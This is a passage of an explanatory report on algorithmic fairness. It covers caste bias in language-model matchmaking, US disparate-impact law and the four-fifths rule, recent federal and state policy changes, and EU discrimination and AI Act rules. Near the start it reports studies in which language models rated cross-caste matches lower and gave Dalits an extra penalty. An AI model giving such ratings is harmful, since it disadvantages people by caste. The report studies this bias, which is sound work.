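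That average counts differences in either direction, so it doesn't show that the same groups always lose. To check this, Nair and colleagues measured how consistently each model ranked the groups, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for the same order every time. The highest average was 0.34, so the rankings were more consistent than chance, but much of the variation followed no fixed order. The test also didn't combine identities, so it can't show how the models would advise a Dalit woman from a village.

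The clearest caste hierarchy appeared in matchmaking. *Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) took real profiles from an Indian marriage website, varied the caste and income, and asked five families of models to rate each match from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a given caste. Matches within a caste scored up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. Ratings fell as the two castes got further apart in the traditional hierarchy, and Dalits received an additional penalty.

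The models rated social acceptance, marital stability and cultural compatibility, so their ratings may partly reflect real prejudice accurately. In a 2012 survey that Naik and colleagues cite, about 5% of Indian marriages were between people of different castes. But a matchmaking service that ranked people by these ratings would show its users fewer partners from other castes and so help keep that figure low. Even accurate, well-calibrated ratings would have this effect, which is a reason to prefer independence here.

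## United States and European law: which gap counts and who may use the attribute

India's reservations openly assign places by group. American employment law forbids most such preferences, but for half a century it has also let people challenge neutral-looking hiring methods that exclude one group much more often than another. An engineer who debiases a model to avoid such a challenge may expose the employer to a claim of deliberate discrimination.

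### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Treating someone worse for one of these reasons is called disparate treatment. It includes rejecting applicants because they are women and setting a lower hiring standard for women than for men.

A practice has a disparate impact when it applies to everyone but harms one group more than others. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with doing the job well, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. Congress wrote the doctrine into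 Title VII in 1991.

A disparate-impact claim has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by proving that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

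A debiased model could be that alternative. In the census test, debiasing lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, so an employer in a similar position could argue that the two models were not equally effective. The recidivism network was 70% accurate with or without its adversary. An applicant would have a much better case if debiasing a hiring model also left its accuracy unchanged.

### The four-fifths rule and the census model

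Federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule of thumb, a difference in hiring counts as evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-favored group (Narla, 2026, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*). Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if there were few applicants.

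Before debiasing, the census model labeled 8.2% of women and 25.4% of men high earners, a ratio of 0.32. Afterward the rates were 11.8% and 21.9%, a ratio of 0.54. That is still far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, although the debiased model's error rates are nearly equal. These ratios are not a legal finding, because the model selected nobody for a job. Narla points out that American credit law does not adopt the rule either.

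A perfect predictor would have a ratio of 0.36, since 10.9% of the women in the test set had high incomes, compared with 30.0% of the men. Under the earlier formula for selection rates, FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR), a model with equal error rates for women and men could reach 0.80 only if its true positive rate were at most about two and a half times its false positive rate. The debiased model found roughly 56% of high earners and mislabeled 7% of low earners as high earners. A model with equal error rates that found the same share of high earners would have to mislabel about 22% of low earners to meet the four-fifths rule.

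The ratio also depends on which outcome counts as selection. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, but the lender refuses the second group twice as often.

The four-fifths rule measures independence, but an employer that fails it can still defend its test by validating it under the guidelines, for example by showing that scores correlate with job performance. The guidelines also warn that a test may be unfair if one group scores lower without doing correspondingly worse on the job, which is close to a violation of sufficiency. None of these checks involves separation, the criterion that the census adversary enforced. An employer could therefore equalize error rates, still fail the four-fifths rule and end up with weaker evidence that its test is valid. In the census experiment, debiasing made the "high income" label much less reliable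 for women.

### Using the attribute in training

An adversary needs examples labeled with the protected attribute, and some debiased predictors also take the attribute as an input. The toy model from the census experiment gave group membership a negative weight. In a hiring test, such a weight would subtract points from everyone in one group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

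Withholding the attribute from the finished model avoids an explicit adjustment, but the model can still offset the gap through proxies. *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2018) illustrates this with synthetic hiring data in which men averaged 11 years of work experience and women 5. Women also had longer hair, but past hiring depended only on experience. A model trained to narrow the hiring gap without applicants' sex as an input learned to reward long hair.

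Suppose such a model counts every 5 centimeters of hair as an extra year of experience and hires anyone who scores at least 12. A woman with ten years of experience and 5 centimeters of hair scores 11 and is rejected. A man with eight years and 25 centimeters scores 13 and is hired. A simple ten-year requirement would have reversed both decisions. The model hires more women overall, but it rejects this woman in favor of a less experienced man because her hair is short.

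Lipton and colleagues argue that a model without the sex column can still treat men and women differently, just as it could with the column, if its other inputs fully reveal sex. If those inputs reveal sex only partly, the model rewards people for resembling the group it is meant to help. Lipton and colleagues also proved that separate cut-offs for each group give the best accuracy for a chosen balance of selection rates, so someone who wants to narrow the gap would do better to use the attribute openly. But American employers may not use separate cut-offs, so the argument is more useful as a criticism of the law than as a guide to complying with it.

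The main reply is that using an attribute in training differs from using it in a decision. A finished model that doesn't receive sex gives identical scores to a man and a woman with otherwise identical files. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) offers some support. New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Choosing a training objective resembles designing a test more than it resembles New Haven's decision, which is closer to changing scores after seeing who passed. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that using race to decide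 which other traits an algorithm should rely on is not necessarily disparate treatment.

This reply is strongest when debiasing makes a model stop using an input that is irrelevant to the job, and weakest in the hair example, where the model started using one. An engineer can check which has happened by comparing how much each input contributes to the model's output before and after debiasing.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view. It considers even a race-neutral step intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance, and it bases this position partly on a dissent by Justice Samuel Alito. Under this view, an employer that added an adversary to hire more Black applicants would be liable even if the finished model did not take race as an input. No American court appears to have decided whether adversarial debiasing is disparate treatment.

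Employers with only a small gap also have a technical reason for caution. Narla applied group-specific cut-offs to models in eight evaluations, including some in lending, health care and education. The cut-offs reduced the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5.

### Federal policy since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it national policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority (Crowell & Moring, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination*, 2025). The stated reason was that the threat of lawsuits all but forces businesses to consider race and balance their numbers by race.

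Agencies then began to remove the disparate-impact doctrine from their own rules. The Justice Department did so in December 2025 for Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programs receiving federal money. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department made the same change for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). KFF's October brief, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), describes the health department's final rule. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, joining the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other agencies (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

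In June 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, rescinded guidelines from 1979 that had encouraged employers to respond to adverse impact with measures that took race or sex into account. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith. An employer that trains an adversary on race labels has therefore lost a possible defense.

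On December 8, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that companies misused the data to favor some groups in hiring and promotion (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replied that erasing the data would only make discrimination harder to prove.

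Those reports give totals by job category, which are too coarse to train an adversary. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission also wants to drop the requirement to keep records that allow hiring methods to be analyzed by race, sex and ethnicity. That change could matter more for debiasing, because without such records an employer cannot train an adversary or check whether it worked.

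The four-fifths rule may soon end too. The commission's July agenda projected that it would rescind its selection guidelines in November, effective January 2027. The agenda stated that this would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commissioners approved the rescission on December 8, also by 2–1. The claim needs confirmation, because TrustList is a minor website and NPR's account of that day's vote covers only the reporting requirement.

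### Should liability depend on intent?

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability is constitutional only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. Under this view, employers would only have to show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements would be presumed relevant to the job.

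Its main argument is that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to hire by race until the racial balance looks acceptable. Proving that a test is valid can also be expensive. For one type of validation study, the guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation.

The census arithmetic partly supports this argument. When base rates differ, even a perfect predictor can fail the four-fifths rule, and an employer who treats 0.80 as a target may have to make worse predictions to reach it. But Title VII doesn't require employers to meet this ratio. An employer has a defense if its test predicts performance, and otherwise has little reason to keep the test.

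The opinion is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. Under the opinion, a diploma requirement and an aptitude test would be presumed relevant to the job, but the Supreme Court rejected such requirements in 1971, even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the case involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the company, but the Court's stated reasoning was about consequences, and Congress later put the burden of proving business necessity on employers.

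Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues for disparate impact liability in AI hiring. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, points out that a screening tool can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. The hiring model that marked down graduates of women's colleges is an example. A rejected graduate would struggle to prove that anyone had intended this, but could show that the model rejected more women and that attending a women's college has no bearing on the job.

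For now, applicants can still make that argument in court. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private lawsuits or claims under state law. An employer that stops testing its models because federal agencies have lost interest would face considerable legal risk.

### State laws and Colorado's retreat

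Some states and cities have added rules for AI in hiring. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers must publish each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, the same ratio used in the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no minimum ratio.

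Colorado went further in 2024, with a law that required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law did not count testing a system to reduce bias, or widening an applicant pool to increase diversity, as discrimination. A December 2025 executive order on state AI laws said the law might force models to produce false results.

This complaint has some merit, since the debiased model in the census test mislabeled more low-earning women as high earners. But the recidivism network lost almost no accuracy, so debiasing does not always make results less truthful.

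Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law in April 2026. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, the Justice Department filed its own complaint two weeks later, alleging among other things that the law imposed unconstitutional race- and sex-conscious duties on companies. Colorado replaced the law in May, before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new version starts on January 1, 2027, and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) adds that the new version focuses on disclosure and omits both the bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged.

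### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

European Union law also distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, from applying a neutral rule with unequal effects. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it would put people of one racial or ethnic origin "at a particular disadvantage", unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other directives apply similar tests to sex and, in employment, to religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Intent is irrelevant. The "necessary" standard is higher than the "helpful" standard that the Office of Legal Counsel proposes for American employers.

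European law has no four-fifths rule. In the *Seymour-Smith* case of 1999, the Court of Justice considered a British rule that workers needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this requirement, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought this difference did not look considerable, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for years. Without a fixed ratio, judges have more discretion, which makes it harder for engineers to predict what will pass.

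The Court has sometimes put equal treatment ahead of accurate prediction. In *Test-Achats* (2011), it struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics showed different risks. Insurers now have to charge men and women with otherwise identical files the same premium, so if their average costs differ, premiums cannot be calibrated within each sex.

Openly correcting a gap is risky in Europe too. EU law permits some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but in *Abrahamsson* (2000) the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex over a better-qualified candidate of the other sex. A model that added points for being a woman could have the same effect.

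### Sensitive data under the AI Act

European data protection law generally forbids engineers to process information about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, to look for harmful biases in their data and take measures against them. As an exception to the general ban, it allows these providers to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct such biases.

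Sex and age are not on the list of sensitive data, so an engineer could train the census adversary under the ordinary data protection rules. An adversary for ethnicity would need the exception, which requires the provider to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not correct the bias effectively. The provider must also restrict access to the ethnicity data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

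The first condition could become harder to meet as debiasing without labels improves. A regulator might cite H-SAL, which used people's profile texts instead, as evidence that ethnic labels are unnecessary, although H-SAL was less accurate and the profiles may reveal someone's ethnicity. The duty to delete also makes it harder to check for the problem found in the chest X-ray results. A model that is fair at one hospital can be unfair at the next, and a provider that has deleted its labels would need to collect new ones to find out.

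The exception covers collecting and processing the data, but doesn't make it lawful to treat people differently because of that data. The AI Act also doesn't define bias as unequal selection rates, unequal error rates or poor calibration, so a provider still has to choose a criterion and defend it under discrimination law.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing both the exception and the timetable. The proposal would also let companies that use AI systems, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, process sensitive data to correct bias, with safeguards. It would postpone the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2, 2026, the date set in the 2024 act, to December 2, 2027, at the latest. Parliament and the member states took up the proposal in 2026, so a company should check the current consolidated text of the act before relying on the original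 date or exception.
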